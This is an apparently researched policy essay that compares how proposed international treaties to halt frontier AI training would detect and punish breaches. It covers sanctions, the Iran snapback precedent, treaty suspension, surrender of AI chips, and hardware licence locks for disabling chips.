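PauseAI has revised its proposal since October 2024, and the version dated 4 February 2025 no longer defines forbidden models by comparison with GPT-4. It requires a developer to guarantee safety if a model has more than a trillion parameters, takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or is expected to score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. The first two tests are matters of fact, but the third depends on a forecast, so a developer who expected 84% and got 88% could claim to have broken no rule.

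An international agency would also have to approve any training run above a certain size, and PauseAI gives one billion parameters as an example. By a common rule of thumb, training a model of that size takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which a single H100 could do in three days at half its peak speed. An agency that took the example literally would get a huge number of applications. It would also miss many violations, because satellites can't detect a single chip in an office.

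PauseAI lists ways to detect forbidden training, from tracking chips to rewarding whistleblowers. But neither version of its proposal explains who would rule on a violation, how quickly, or what would happen to the state responsible. The 2025 version does require the treaty-making process to be fast and "impervious to vetoes by any single country". By April 2026, PauseAI had added a veto that would let a large enough coalition of countries block the release of a safe superhuman system, or object to the values its developers had given it. This veto applies to systems already judged safe, so it would not help against a state that trained a system in secret.

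*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) supplies much of the missing detail. One of its eight authors, Joep Meindertsma, works with PauseAI. The paper compares enforcement to taxation, where employers withhold payroll tax before paying workers and the tax office pursues underpayment afterwards. Similarly, licences could prevent a forbidden run, and governments could seize chips or fine a data centre if prevention failed.

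The penalties vary with the offence. A chipmaker that exceeded its production quota could lose its licence, its suppliers and its public contracts. Cloud companies that failed to check their customers could face fines, then bans, then prosecution. The precedent is TD Bank, which American authorities fined $1.3 billion in 2024 for failing to check its customers. If inventories didn't match or someone moved equipment without declaring it, the oversight body could refuse further components and trigger "coordinated international sanctions". Most of these penalties fall on companies, as in *A Narrow Path*.

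Al Ramiah and colleagues leave open who would decide. The oversight body could be a treaty organisation or an arrangement among the main chip-producing countries. For tracking chips, they accept that it might have no formal authority over states and could only report problems for national regulators to act on. For export controls, they suggest a council under the G7, the OECD or the UN. They also want states to be able to request challenge inspections, but they don't say who would have to approve one or how soon inspectors would get in.

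Licensing might make a formal ruling less important. If chips needed regular permission to keep working, the licensing authority could refuse to renew it when a chip turned up in a prohibited country, without first proving that anyone had broken a rule. This would be much faster than MIRI's procedure, but the authority would in effect be deciding the case itself. An owner who had done nothing wrong would need a way to get the chips running again, which the paper does not provide.

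Their account of the precedents is a little generous. They write that under the Chemical Weapons Convention, violations found by inspectors lead to sanctions and a loss of access to controlled substances, but in practice a response depends on political decisions by member states. They do acknowledge that both the nuclear and the chemical regimes have struggled with powerful or uncooperative states.

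### The procedures compared

In the table, "none" means that the text provides none. The row for *A Narrow Path* covers only the first phase.

| Draft | Who alleges | Who decides | Deadline | Listed responses | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement | Any party | United States and China, by consensus | 36 hours to acknowledge, 5 days to clarify; none for the ruling | Remedies such as sanctions; Protective Actions | None |
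| MIRI book draft | Any party | Majority of the 15-member council | Same, unless the 24-hour voting rule applies | Same | None |
| Conditional treaty | Not specified | Institutes decide on danger; nobody decides on a breach | None | Pause of the dangerous model | None |
| Compute-cap treaty | Any party; reporting is a duty | Nobody | None | Consultation between the states concerned | None |
| *A Narrow Path* | National regulators, against companies | National regulators | Presumably set by national law | Stopping runs, revoking licences, prosecution, dissolving companies | Presumably set by national law |
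| PauseAI, 2025 version | Not specified | Nobody; an agency approves runs | None | None | None |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Inspectors and auditors; states may request inspections | An oversight body whose form is undecided | None | Fines, refused licences, loss of chips and tools, sanctions | None |

A long list of penalties does not make up for the lack of a decision-maker. A government considering a secret training run would want to know how likely anyone was to impose the penalties, and it couldn't judge that from the list alone.

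### Agreement on the goal first

The campaign groups probably say little about enforcement because they want governments to agree on the goal first. Miotti's draft fits this explanation, since it puts the ban in its second article and leaves the agency to later negotiations. PauseAI also spends much of its effort on public opinion. Its organisers describe a member of the European Parliament who agreed with them but said she could not act without public support. Detailed voting rules would not have helped her, and a sanctions clause might have given her opponents something to attack.

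Some treaties have succeeded after leaving their procedures for handling breaches to be settled later. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, left its non-compliance procedure to later meetings, and member states adopted a permanent one within five years. The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975 without inspections, fared worse. The Soviet Union, which had joined, secretly expanded its weapons programme. Talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

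AI training looks more like the second case. Cheating on a training ban might give a state a decisive advantage over its rivals, whereas cheating on the ozone rules gave it cheaper refrigerators. Postponing enforcement would also require a second round of negotiation, and PauseAI warns that ordinary treaty-making takes years and that "we may not have that time". Even a five-year delay, as with the ozone rules, would be far too long for groups that expect dangerous systems within a few years.

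Postponing enforcement may also make the goal harder to agree on. PauseAI writes that countries can't be expected to risk their competitive advantage by pausing for long if others do not pause too. If that is right, a government needs assurance that its rivals will also pause before it agrees to sign, and a promise to negotiate about inspectors later provides little.

A campaign page meant to win supporters doesn't need fifteen articles and can reasonably stop at demanding an agency with inspectors. Miotti's draft, however, is in treaty form and would take effect 60 days after only two states had ratified it, even if the agency didn't exist yet. A short interim clause would help. For example, it could let any member ask the chair of the yearly conference to appoint a panel of experts, which would have 30 days to report on whether a run had crossed 10²⁴ FLOP. The clause would also have to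 oblige the accused state to give the panel access to the site.

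## Sanctions and other measures short of force

Of the texts in treaty form, only the two MIRI drafts list what may happen to a government after a finding of breach. Under Article XI(3), the Executive Council can "require" additional monitoring or restrictions on AI activities, "require" the government to give up AI hardware, "call for" sanctions, or "recommend" that parties take Protective Actions. These are examples, and the council can also just issue a reprimand. Article XII adds measures that any party can take without waiting for the council and that should normally come before force.

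| Measure | Article | Who decides | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| More monitoring or restrictions | XI | Executive Council | The state in breach |
| Giving up AI hardware | XI | Executive Council | The state in breach |
| Sanctions | XI | The council calls for them; each party chooses | Nobody |
| Protective Actions | XI and XII | The council may recommend them; each party chooses | Nobody |
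| Trade and asset restrictions, visa bans | XII | Each party | Nobody |
| Appeal to the UN Security Council | XII | Security Council | Every UN member, if the Security Council orders sanctions |

### What the council can require

Only the two "require" measures create a duty, and only for the state in breach. Article XI doesn't contain a promise to obey the council, although the book draft's Article I obliges parties to carry out the treaty's "obligations, measures, and verification arrangements". A government that ignored the council would probably commit a second breach, to which the council could respond with the same list of measures.

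Extra monitoring adds little at declared sites, because the technical body can already tighten controls there without a finding of breach. Article VII of the MIRI agreement lets it limit the speed of chips or the bandwidth between them. Scher and colleagues explain that training with 2025 methods needs much more bandwidth than running a finished model, so a data centre with slow connections between its chips could run models but not train them. A finding of breach would matter more elsewhere, because the council could then, for example, require the government to admit inspectors to buildings with no declared chips, or to stop training runs that would otherwise be legal. Under the MIRI agreement, however, either the United States or China could block even extra monitoring of itself.

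### A call for sanctions

When the council calls for sanctions, each government decides whether to impose them. Sanctions cost the countries that impose them, and a country that keeps trading may gain the business the others give up. Kaplow (2015), who studied enforcement of the nuclear nonproliferation rules, argues that states consider how likely punishment is to succeed and how much the violation will harm them. They judge this partly from the other treaties and organisations the violator has joined. A new AI treaty would have few related agreements around it, so governments would have less evidence for that judgment.

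A call from the council might still help governments coordinate, and a finding of breach would support their legal case. A state needs no special justification to refuse visas. Freezing another government's assets or breaking a trade agreement is normally unlawful, but general international law permits it as a countermeasure against a breach. Countermeasures must be proportionate and end once the violator complies.

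The drafts protect governments that use force better than governments that use sanctions. Article XII forbids parties to answer a measured Protective Action with reprisals or sanctions, but it doesn't forbid them to retaliate against trade restrictions. For example, a violator could not retaliate against Japanese exports because Japan had sabotaged its data centre in line with the article, but it could do so without breaching Article XII if Japan had stopped selling it chipmaking equipment.

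Article XII doesn't specify how long a party must try milder measures before using force. A government could impose a visa ban one day and launch a cyberattack the next, although the council might later find that the attack was unnecessary. The requirement to try milder measures first also doesn't apply in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". A training run that finishes in 58 days is arguably time-sensitive throughout, so the exception could apply to most cases that matter.

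The Chemical Weapons Convention has a clearer sequence. Its council first asks the state to correct the problem by a deadline. If the state doesn't, the conference of all member states may suspend its rights under the Convention until it complies. The conference may recommend collective measures, such as sanctions, where prohibited activities could seriously damage the treaty's purpose, and it must refer particularly grave cases to the United Nations. (The notes in both MIRI texts attribute the power to recommend such measures to the Convention's council, but Article XII of the Convention gives it to the conference.)

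This sequence can be slow. In July 2020 the council gave Syria 90 days to act on findings about chemical attacks in March 2017. Syria didn't comply, and in April 2021, four years after the attacks, the conference voted 87 to 15 to suspend its right to vote and hold office.

The MIRI drafts have no such sequence, no scale that matches the penalty to the breach, and no test for lifting sanctions. They do have a test for ending Protective Actions, which must stop once the technical body certifies that the dangerous activity has ceased. A violator would therefore know how to end an attack on its data centres but not a trade embargo. The drafts could apply the same test to sanctions.

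### Taking the case to the Security Council

An appeal to the UN Security Council could turn a voluntary embargo into a compulsory one. The Council's sanctions bind every UN member, including states that never joined the AI treaty. Duties under the UN Charter also override other agreements, so a government could not use a trade deal as a reason to refuse.

Neither version of Article XI expressly allows the Executive Council to refer matters to the United Nations, though the accompanying notes say that its recommendations "may be similarly escalated" there. This omission matters little, since any UN member can bring a dispute directly to the Security Council.

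UN sanctions need nine of the Security Council's fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. The UN Charter's rule that a party to a dispute must abstain does not apply to votes on sanctions. Under the book draft, eight governments could find China in breach and call for sanctions, but China could veto a Security Council resolution making them binding. Under the MIRI agreement, the United States and China would have to agree on a finding even against a smaller country, and Russia, Britain or France could then still veto UN sanctions.

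### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a mechanism, known as "snapback", that prevented a veto from blocking the return of sanctions. The Security Council lifted its sanctions, but any participant in the deal could complain of serious non-performance. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and a permanent member that wanted them back could veto that vote.

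France, Germany and Britain triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received only four votes and failed without a veto. The sanctions returned on 27 September, according to Gulf News' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). They freeze Iranian assets abroad, ban arms deals and penalise work on ballistic missiles.

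Russia and China do not accept that the sanctions returned. They deny that the European governments had the right to trigger snapback, and they argue that the 2015 resolution expired on 18 October 2025, as JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel* reported. That date was three weeks after the sanctions were supposed to return.

The dispute soon affected enforcement. Snapback had also restored the committee that oversees the sanctions and authorised a panel of experts to look for violations. The UN Secretary-General proposed members for the panel, but they were never approved. By August 2026 the Security Council had gone a record eight months without agreeing who would lead its committees that year, according to *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026).

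On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council. The resolution received 23 votes in favour, according to Al-Ahed News' *The UN Security Council Holds a Meeting on the Iranian Nuclear File* (2026), which relays Iran's state news agency. Eight days later Russia and China vetoed a one-year extension of the expert panel, which 11 members had supported. They could not stop the Council from discussing the referral on 27 October, because the veto doesn't apply to procedural votes. Likewise, a permanent member accused of secret training could block any sanctions but might be unable to prevent a debate about the accusation.

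At the start of October, the British government said in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts’ mandate* that the Iran sanctions still bound every UN member, but acknowledged that the panel would "no longer operate". The United States planned a separate multinational panel, according to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). A group of states had already set up its own monitoring team for North Korea after a Russian veto ended the UN's monitoring there in 2024.

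The United States meanwhile kept adding its own sanctions. On 23 November it targeted 30 exchange houses, front companies and facilitators allegedly involved in Iranian "shadow banking". The US Treasury had identified about $14.7 billion of possibly related transactions since January 2025, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026). In early December 2026, the Western powers considered UN sanctions on Iran to be in force, Russia and China considered them void, and no UN panel was checking compliance.

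It is hard to tell whether the sanctions changed Iran's nuclear policy. The United States and Israel had bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and inspectors have been unable to verify its stockpile of enriched uranium since then. Any effect of the sanctions is also hard to separate from the effects of the war that began in 2026.

Drafters of an AI treaty could copy snapback by asking the Security Council to adopt sanctions in advance and suspend them until someone reports a breach. The permanent members might accept this for other countries, but probably not for themselves. To avoid a dispute like the one over Iran, the resolution should name who may trigger the sanctions and have no expiry date. It should also appoint the monitors in advance. The 30-day wait would have to be shorter, because 30 days is about half of a 58-day training run.

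### Evidence from nuclear programmes

Miller (2014) found in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that since the late 1970s American sanctions have failed to halt nuclear weapons programmes already under way, but the threat of sanctions has deterred other states from starting. He used a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset of US sanctions episodes, and detailed case studies of the South Korean and Taiwanese weapons programmes.

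Counting only the sanctions that were imposed makes sanctions look less effective than they are, because it leaves out the governments that the threat deterred. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten governments want a nuclear bomb. Eight depend heavily on American trade and protection, so the threat of sanctions stops them before they begin. The other two go ahead, and sanctions fail to stop either. The count would show two failures, although the threat had prevented eight programmes.

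The historical totals are consistent with Miller's account. Nearly a dozen states began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since, according to *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile from his time there. These totals alone can't show that sanctions caused the decline, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, and the end of the Cold War two decades later may also have contributed. Miller tries to separate these influences using statistics and case studies. In an ISSF roundtable on his later book, reviewer Julia MacDonald found his argument about sanctions from the mid-1970s onwards convincing.

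If the same holds for AI, sanctions would do little against a training run that has already started, because the run could finish before they had any economic effect. They would be useful for deterring governments from building a secret cluster in the first place. That only works if governments expect sanctions, and they can't be very sure of them when the council can only call for them. The American threat became credible after Congress began passing laws in the 1970s that made penalties mandatory. Parties to an AI treaty could pass similar laws that automatically impose specified sanctions after a finding of breach. This would give the council's call more force without involving the Security Council.

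The threat would also work better against some countries than others. Miller finds that states are most vulnerable when they depend on the United States for trade and security. A coalition that also included China could threaten more countries than the United States could alone, but neither the United States nor China is nearly as vulnerable as South Korea or Taiwan was in the 1970s.

Deterrence also requires a believable promise to lift sanctions, or not to impose them, if a state complies. Miller argued in CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019) that the United States had badly damaged the credibility of its promises. Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, but severe sanctions remained. In 2018 the United States withdrew from the Iran deal and reimposed its sanctions, despite evidence that Iran was complying. The MIRI drafts do not say when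 sanctions would end, which weakens the threat because a government that expects sanctions whatever it does has little reason to comply.

### Suspending the treaty

General international law already provides a remedy that the drafts don't mention. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a "material breach" by one party can entitle others to suspend a treaty. A breach is material if it violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. Secretly training a frontier model would surely qualify, but submitting a chip register a week late would not. The United States never ratified the Vienna Convention but regards much of it as binding customary law.

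For most treaties with many members, a party that isn't specially affected by a breach can suspend the treaty only if all the other innocent parties agree. It can act alone, however, if a material breach "radically changes the position of every party". The lawyers who drafted this exception had disarmament treaties in mind, since a country that has given up its weapons is in a very different position once a neighbour rearms. An AI halt would probably fall under the exception too. If China carried out a forbidden training run, the United States and every other innocent party could each suspend the treaty for itself and lawfully resume training.

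In February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, citing Russia's breach, and gave notice of withdrawal. Russia immediately announced its own suspension. That August, 16 days after the withdrawal took effect, the United States tested a missile of a type the treaty had banned.

Suspension would also let a government avoid the MIRI drafts' withdrawal rules, which require twelve months' notice and the removal or disabling of covered chip clusters. A state suspending a treaty under the Vienna Convention normally gives three months' notice, or less in cases of special urgency, and could keep its chips. If another party objects, the two must seek a peaceful settlement, but there may be no court with authority to decide the dispute. Each government would at first judge for itself whether the breach was material. Under the MIRI agreement,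 the accused power could veto the finding of breach, but the accuser could still claim a right to suspend.

Drafters can exclude this right, because a treaty's own provisions on breach take precedence over Article 60. Neither Article XI nor Article XII says that its remedies are the only ones, so although a government might argue that they already replace the right, a sentence expressly excluding it would be safer. The treaty should also forbid parties to resume training as a countermeasure, because a government could otherwise use that legal ground to reach the same result.

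There are good arguments for and against letting parties suspend their obligations when another party cheats. If MIRI is right that superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it, a second forbidden training run only adds to the danger of the first. Excluding suspension would also prevent a false accusation from restarting the race. But a government that hopes to gain a lead by cheating may be deterred if it knows its rivals would immediately start training too. The United States or China might also refuse to sign a treaty that obliged it to stand still while the other cheated.

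The drafters could limit which provisions a party may suspend in response to a breach, since the Vienna Convention allows partial suspension. Parties could, for example, stop sharing information with a violator or stop approving chip sales to it, while everyone remained bound by the limits on training and research. Miotti's treaty leaves parties free to suspend any provision, including the limits on training. It contains no sanctions of its own, so the right to resume training would be one of the few formal responses its members had.

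## Surrender, custody and disabling of AI chips

A government that suspended the treaty could resume training only if it still had the chips. The MIRI drafts contain four ways to deny a government the use of its chips, but don't clearly separate them. The council could order the government to surrender them. Another state or an agency could hold them in custody. Technicians could disable them in place, temporarily or permanently. Another party could also seize them by force.

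### The clause behind each measure

Article XI(3)(b) lets the council "require relinquishment of AI hardware" after it finds a violation. The book draft defines AI hardware to include networking, power and cooling equipment as well as chips. The clause doesn't limit the order to the hardware involved in the violation, so a government caught with a secret cluster might also lose chips it had properly declared.

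No clause imposes custody of chips as a penalty. Article XI requires a state to give up hardware but does not specify who receives it. The closest model is the withdrawal rule, under which a departing state must move its covered clusters abroad to approved control or make them permanently unusable.

Article V(7) forbids unsupervised destruction of chips, and even a broken chip counts as working until the technical body has certified its destruction. The article doesn't authorise anyone to order destruction as a punishment. Article VII has milder ways to disable chips. Owners must switch off any chips whose activity the technical body can't verify, and the MIRI agreement also lists remote deactivation by the council as a possible tool.

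Article XII(3) includes the "interdiction or seizure of covered chip clusters" among Protective Actions, so a party could take chips by force on credible evidence, before any ruling. (Whether international law would allow this is a separate question.)

| Measure | Clause | Who decides | Finding of breach needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrender | XI(3)(b) | Executive Council | Yes |
| Custody | None as a penalty | Not specified | Not specified |
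| Switching off | VII(3) | Technical body | No |
| Remote deactivation | VII(1)(d), MIRI agreement only | Executive Council | No |
| Destruction | V(7) sets the method | Not specified | Not specified |
| Seizure by force | XII(3) | Any party | No |

Switching off the chips at a declared site is probably the quickest of these measures short of force, because the technical body can order it whenever it has a doubt it can't resolve. Under the MIRI agreement, the United States or China could still veto the order.

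### Chips in known places

Article V makes all of these measures easier by bringing covered clusters together in declared facilities. A surrender order can list chips by serial number, and a custodian can check a delivery against the register. Technicians know which building to switch off, and a government planning a raid would know where it is.

Scher and colleagues outline a possible timetable in which monitoring begins at every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day and at every cluster above 1,000 by the tenth day. Smaller clusters would move into larger, secure facilities, where their owners could keep using them remotely. Since a few big data centres hold most of the world's AI chips, authorities would be monitoring most of the chips long before they had found every small cluster.

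Both sets of notes acknowledge that consolidation would make it easier for other parties to "disable" a country's chips (the MIRI agreement) or "destroy" them (the *If Anyone Builds It* website). The website gives Iran as a precedent. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran kept its working enrichment centrifuges at two sites, Natanz and Fordow, and Israel and the United States struck both in June 2025. Those strikes give governments a reason to keep some chips off the register.

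A surrender order also does little about chips that nobody has registered. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) adds that newer methods let one training run combine different kinds of hardware. A violator could therefore add older, unregistered chips to its registered ones and cross a limit without the regulator noticing.

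### A surrender order for 10,000 H100s

The drafts don't describe how a surrender would work, but the steps follow from what inspectors would need to know. An order for a declared site with 10,000 H100s would have to list the chips' serial numbers, specify what other equipment to surrender, and set a date for the surrender.

Inspectors would first compare the list with the chips in the building's 1,250 eight-chip servers. A random sample would give a quick check. Inspectors would have to examine about 1,600 chips to have a 95% chance of noticing a problem if 17 were missing or fake, one more than the 16 that anyone may own unmonitored.

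A serial number doesn't prove a chip's identity, since an owner could relabel a cheaper chip. Secret keys stored on the chip are better, but someone with physical access might extract them. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying chips by fingerprints of the hardware itself, so that an owner can't pass off a decoy as a chip that has left the building. The method is designed for checking location, but inspectors could also use it for an inventory if they had recorded the fingerprints in advance.

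The chips should be switched off before they are packed for transfer. Article V requires 14 days' notice of a transfer except in emergencies, and in that time the site could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twelve times MIRI's limit for a whole training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes cutting a data centre's main and backup power as the simplest emergency shutdown. Inspectors could confirm it from outside by measuring power draw, checking for on-site generators and perhaps using thermal cameras. Switching off individual servers would leave other computers in the building running, but inspectors would need cameras or visits to verify it. They could then seal the racks. The IAEA does this with nuclear equipment and has more than 23,000 seals in place worldwide.

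Moving the servers would be comparatively easy. Nvidia's own eight-chip server, the DGX H100, weighs 130 kilograms, or 170 with packaging, according to the company's specifications. The whole site's servers would weigh about 210 tonnes in crates, enough for nine or ten truckloads by weight and perhaps twice as many by volume. If a crew of two took half an hour to disconnect, log and pack each server, twenty crews would finish in four working days. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, the chips alone would have cost about $310 million.

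Servers like these also contain storage drives, which might hold a forbidden model or a company's trade secrets. The MIRI agreement bars inspectors from removing storage devices from a facility hosting a declared training run. If that rule also covers a surrender, someone must remove the drives before the servers leave, and the order should specify whether the owner may erase them. Surrendering the chips alone would not affect the model, which the owner could have copied elsewhere.

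On arrival, the recipient would check the serial numbers and fingerprints again, and the technical body would certify the result and update the register. The drafts provide a certificate for destroyed chips but not for surrendered ones. If the council preferred destruction, technicians could do it on site, but the owner couldn't recover much of the $310 million, because Article V(7) bans the resale of parts without permission. Scher and colleagues consider destroying all AI chips instead of monitoring them, which would force a violator to build up chip production first. That is slow and conspicuous, but they aren't convinced the extra time would be worth the cost.

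A violator could also buy replacement chips. Article VI gives sales of AI chips between parties a presumption of approval, and neither draft removes that presumption for a state that has just surrendered its chips. The council could perhaps block new purchases through its power to require "restrictions on AI activities", but saying so explicitly in Article XI would be safer.

### What custody took in practice

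Security Council Resolution 687, which set the terms for Iraq's disarmament after the 1991 Gulf War, combined several of these measures. It required Iraq to accept the "destruction, removal, or rendering harmless" of its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and to hand over material usable in nuclear weapons to the IAEA. A UN commission, UNSCOM, supervised the destruction of tens of thousands of chemical munitions. The last of Iraq's highly enriched uranium left for Russia in February 1994, almost three years after the resolution.

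But Iraq had secretly destroyed many other weapons in 1991 with no inspectors present. UNSCOM spent years digging up fragments and comparing them with incomplete records, but could never fully account for what was missing. The United States and Britain invaded in 2003 partly because they believed Iraq still had such weapons. This history is a strong argument for Article V(7), under which a government can't explain missing chips by claiming to have shredded them.

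Libya shows how quickly equipment can be removed when a government cooperates. It renounced its nuclear weapons programme in December 2003, after secret talks with the United States and Britain. In January 2004 an American plane flew about 25 tonnes of documents and equipment to Tennessee, and a ship followed with heavier equipment in March. But Libya had not got its programme working, and it wanted better relations with the West. A government ordered to give up its best data centres would be much less willing.

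Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons material in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, but it was hard to find a country that would take it. After street protests, Albania refused to host the destruction, so an American crew neutralised about 600 tonnes of the most dangerous chemicals aboard a ship, the *Cape Ray*. The last declared chemicals left Syria in June 2014, more than four months late. Inspectors could never confirm that the declaration was complete, and the chemical attacks of 2017 suggested that it was incomplete.

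The 2015 nuclear deal let Iran keep 6,104 of its roughly 19,000 centrifuges installed. Technicians moved the rest into storage at Natanz, under IAEA monitoring, within about three months. Iran could take machines out of storage only to replace broken ones. It also disabled the core of its Arak reactor by filling it with concrete, which was much harder to reverse than storage. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran resumed expanding enrichment, and the stored centrifuges were still in its territory.

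Chips would be easier to move than Syria's chemicals, because they are neither toxic nor very heavy. They would also be easier to bring back into use than a reactor filled with concrete. A government that kept 10,000 sealed H100s in its own warehouse could break the seals and start training within days, so storage at home would mostly just give other countries a warning. Storage abroad would prevent this, as long as the host country didn't return the chips.

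### Switches, licences and hosts abroad

The notes on withdrawal in both MIRI texts suggest three ways to arrange control over the chips before a dispute begins. The United States and China could each install switches in the other's clusters that could shut them down permanently. All new chips could have locks that stay open only while several states keep approving a licence. Or governments could put important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy the chips if the owner's government left the agreement. The drafters left all three out of their article on withdrawal to keep to "minimal deterrence methods". In the MIRI agreement, the omission is slightly inconsistent with Article VII, which mentions remote deactivation.

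A switch that waits for an "off" signal would be easy to defeat. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains that the owner controls what information reaches the device and could block the signal. A licence avoids this problem because the chip stops if its connection is blocked.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a lock that could disable a chip unless an authority keeps renewing its licence. Each chip would contain thousands of small security circuits, each controlling a simple function the chip needs, such as part of its addition logic. A circuit generates a random number and sends it to the licensing authority, which signs it with a secret key. The circuit checks the signature and, if it is valid, adds to its stored allowance. Every authorised operation uses up some of that allowance. When it reaches zero, the circuit blocks its function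 and the chip's calculations fail. An owner can't reuse an old licence because each one is valid for only one random number.

At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 of the circuits would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. An attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the functions they control.

The length of a licence determines how much computation a violator can still perform after the other parties refuse to renew it. If licences lasted a week, 100,000 H100s could perform up to about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP before they stopped. If they lasted a day, 10,000 H100s could perform about 8.6 × 10²³, just below MIRI's limit for a whole training run. Petrie recommends a period of days, so that a broken network connection doesn't disable compliant owners' chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues would instead give each chip a budget of FLOP, which limits the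 remaining computation directly.

Hosting abroad requires no new chips, and companies already rent computers in other countries. But the owner's military would be unlikely to want its secrets in a foreign data centre, and the host government would need to be independent enough to refuse if the owner demanded its chips back.

### The hardware in 2026

None of the mechanisms for disabling AI chips was ready for a treaty in 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. Physical inspection and power monitoring were deployable now. Hardware off-switches and remote disabling still required research and development, a category for plausible ideas without working prototypes. Joint control by several parties was "speculative", the lowest rating. Nobody had built a prototype of it or worked out basics such as what happens when one of the signatories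 doesn't respond.

Ansari reports an estimate that the metering hardware underlying such enforcement would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it would take another 4 years before enough chips had it. That would be between late 2031 and 2034, counting from his April 2026 paper. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful. They expect mechanisms that could withstand a state secretly trying to cheat to take two to five years to develop, but think owners could retrofit existing chips in one or two years if authorities were already tracking them. Even on their estimate, a treaty signed in 2026 would at first have to rely on inspectors and on disconnecting chips from power.

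Partial locks are closer to existing products than full locks, but weaker. Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock. In one design that Ansari describes, a chip whose licence expires falls to 1% of its normal performance. At that level, 100,000 H100s would still match 1,000 at normal performance, and could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days.

Researchers have made more progress on checking where chips are, which matters for custody abroad. A server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. If signals travel through optical fibre at two thirds of the speed of light, a round trip of one millisecond means that the chip is within 100 kilometres. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that a fast reply shows that a chip is nearby, but a slow one doesn't show that it is far away. An owner can delay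 a reply but can't make it arrive faster than physics allows. The method could therefore confirm that surrendered chips were still in Switzerland, say, but not that anyone had moved them.

Petrie designed his circuits mainly against a secret private project with about $1 billion, and he treats a state that is openly trying to unlock its chips as a harder case. Such a state might make the chips itself and build in a way around the lock. Ansari argues that treaty hardware should aim to make tampering evident, as IAEA seals do, because no lock is perfect. This is reasonable if others can respond to a broken seal in time, but a government that no longer minded being discovered could break the seal anyway.

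### A switch in a rival's hands

The MIRI agreement's consensus rule lets the United States and China each block a surrender order against itself. Licences that needed both countries' signatures would have the opposite effect, because each country could stop the other's chips by not signing, without having to prove a breach. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares such shared control to distributing a veto.

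A rival could use that veto for other purposes. In a trade dispute or a crisis over Taiwan, either government might delay its signatures until the other made concessions. Banks, factories and hospitals might then lose AI services that had nothing to do with superintelligence. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote disabling, more serious than the technical ones, and expects many states to find such leverage unacceptable. China's internet regulator raised a similar concern in July 2025, when it summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and remote shutdown functions in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that the chips had any.

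Adding more signatories would help. With only two, either one signature is enough and a violator can license its own chips, or both are required and each government can stop the other's chips by refusing to sign. If any three of five governments could renew a licence, no single rival could shut down a country's chips, but a violator with two loyal allies could keep its chips running. Ansari notes that researchers have suggested this kind of shared authority but haven't designed it in detail. According to Petrie, sharing the signing key this way would also make it harder to steal, although the chips would stop permanently if an attacker destroyed every copy of the keys.

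*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that the main obstacle to hardware controls is adoption rather than technical feasibility. It suggests that chipmakers might welcome a common standard that opened more markets to them. Adoption may be the main obstacle for ordinary export controls, but Ansari's ratings suggest that the engineering of a lock meant to hold against a major power is also far from finished. A government could reasonably refuse to accept an untested lock.

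### Recipients, owners and users

The drafts don't specify who would receive surrendered chips, and the choice matters more than it did for Libya's equipment. The United States had no use for Libyan centrifuges, but a rival that received 10,000 H100s could use them. If China had to surrender chips to the United States, the penalty would also strengthen China's main competitor in AI. A neutral agency could keep the chips switched off, or rent them out for permitted uses and hold the money for the owner.

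There is also no provision for returning surrendered chips. Because AI chips last only a few years, a temporary surrender can cost nearly as much as a permanent one. If the example site's chips lose their value evenly over four years, they lose about $78 million a year, or $210,000 a day. A government that proved its innocence after two years would get back chips worth half as much.

Many of the chips would belong to companies that had broken no rule. Both MIRI texts leave ownership in private hands, and their notes discuss compensation only for the original move into declared facilities. The notes suggest that the US government could take chips for that move under the Fifth Amendment, which requires it to pay for private property taken for public use. Scher and colleagues also propose that governments buy chips or offer subsidised electricity. The government in breach would bear the penalty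 if it also had to compensate its companies for surrendered chips, but if nobody paid them, the companies would bear it.

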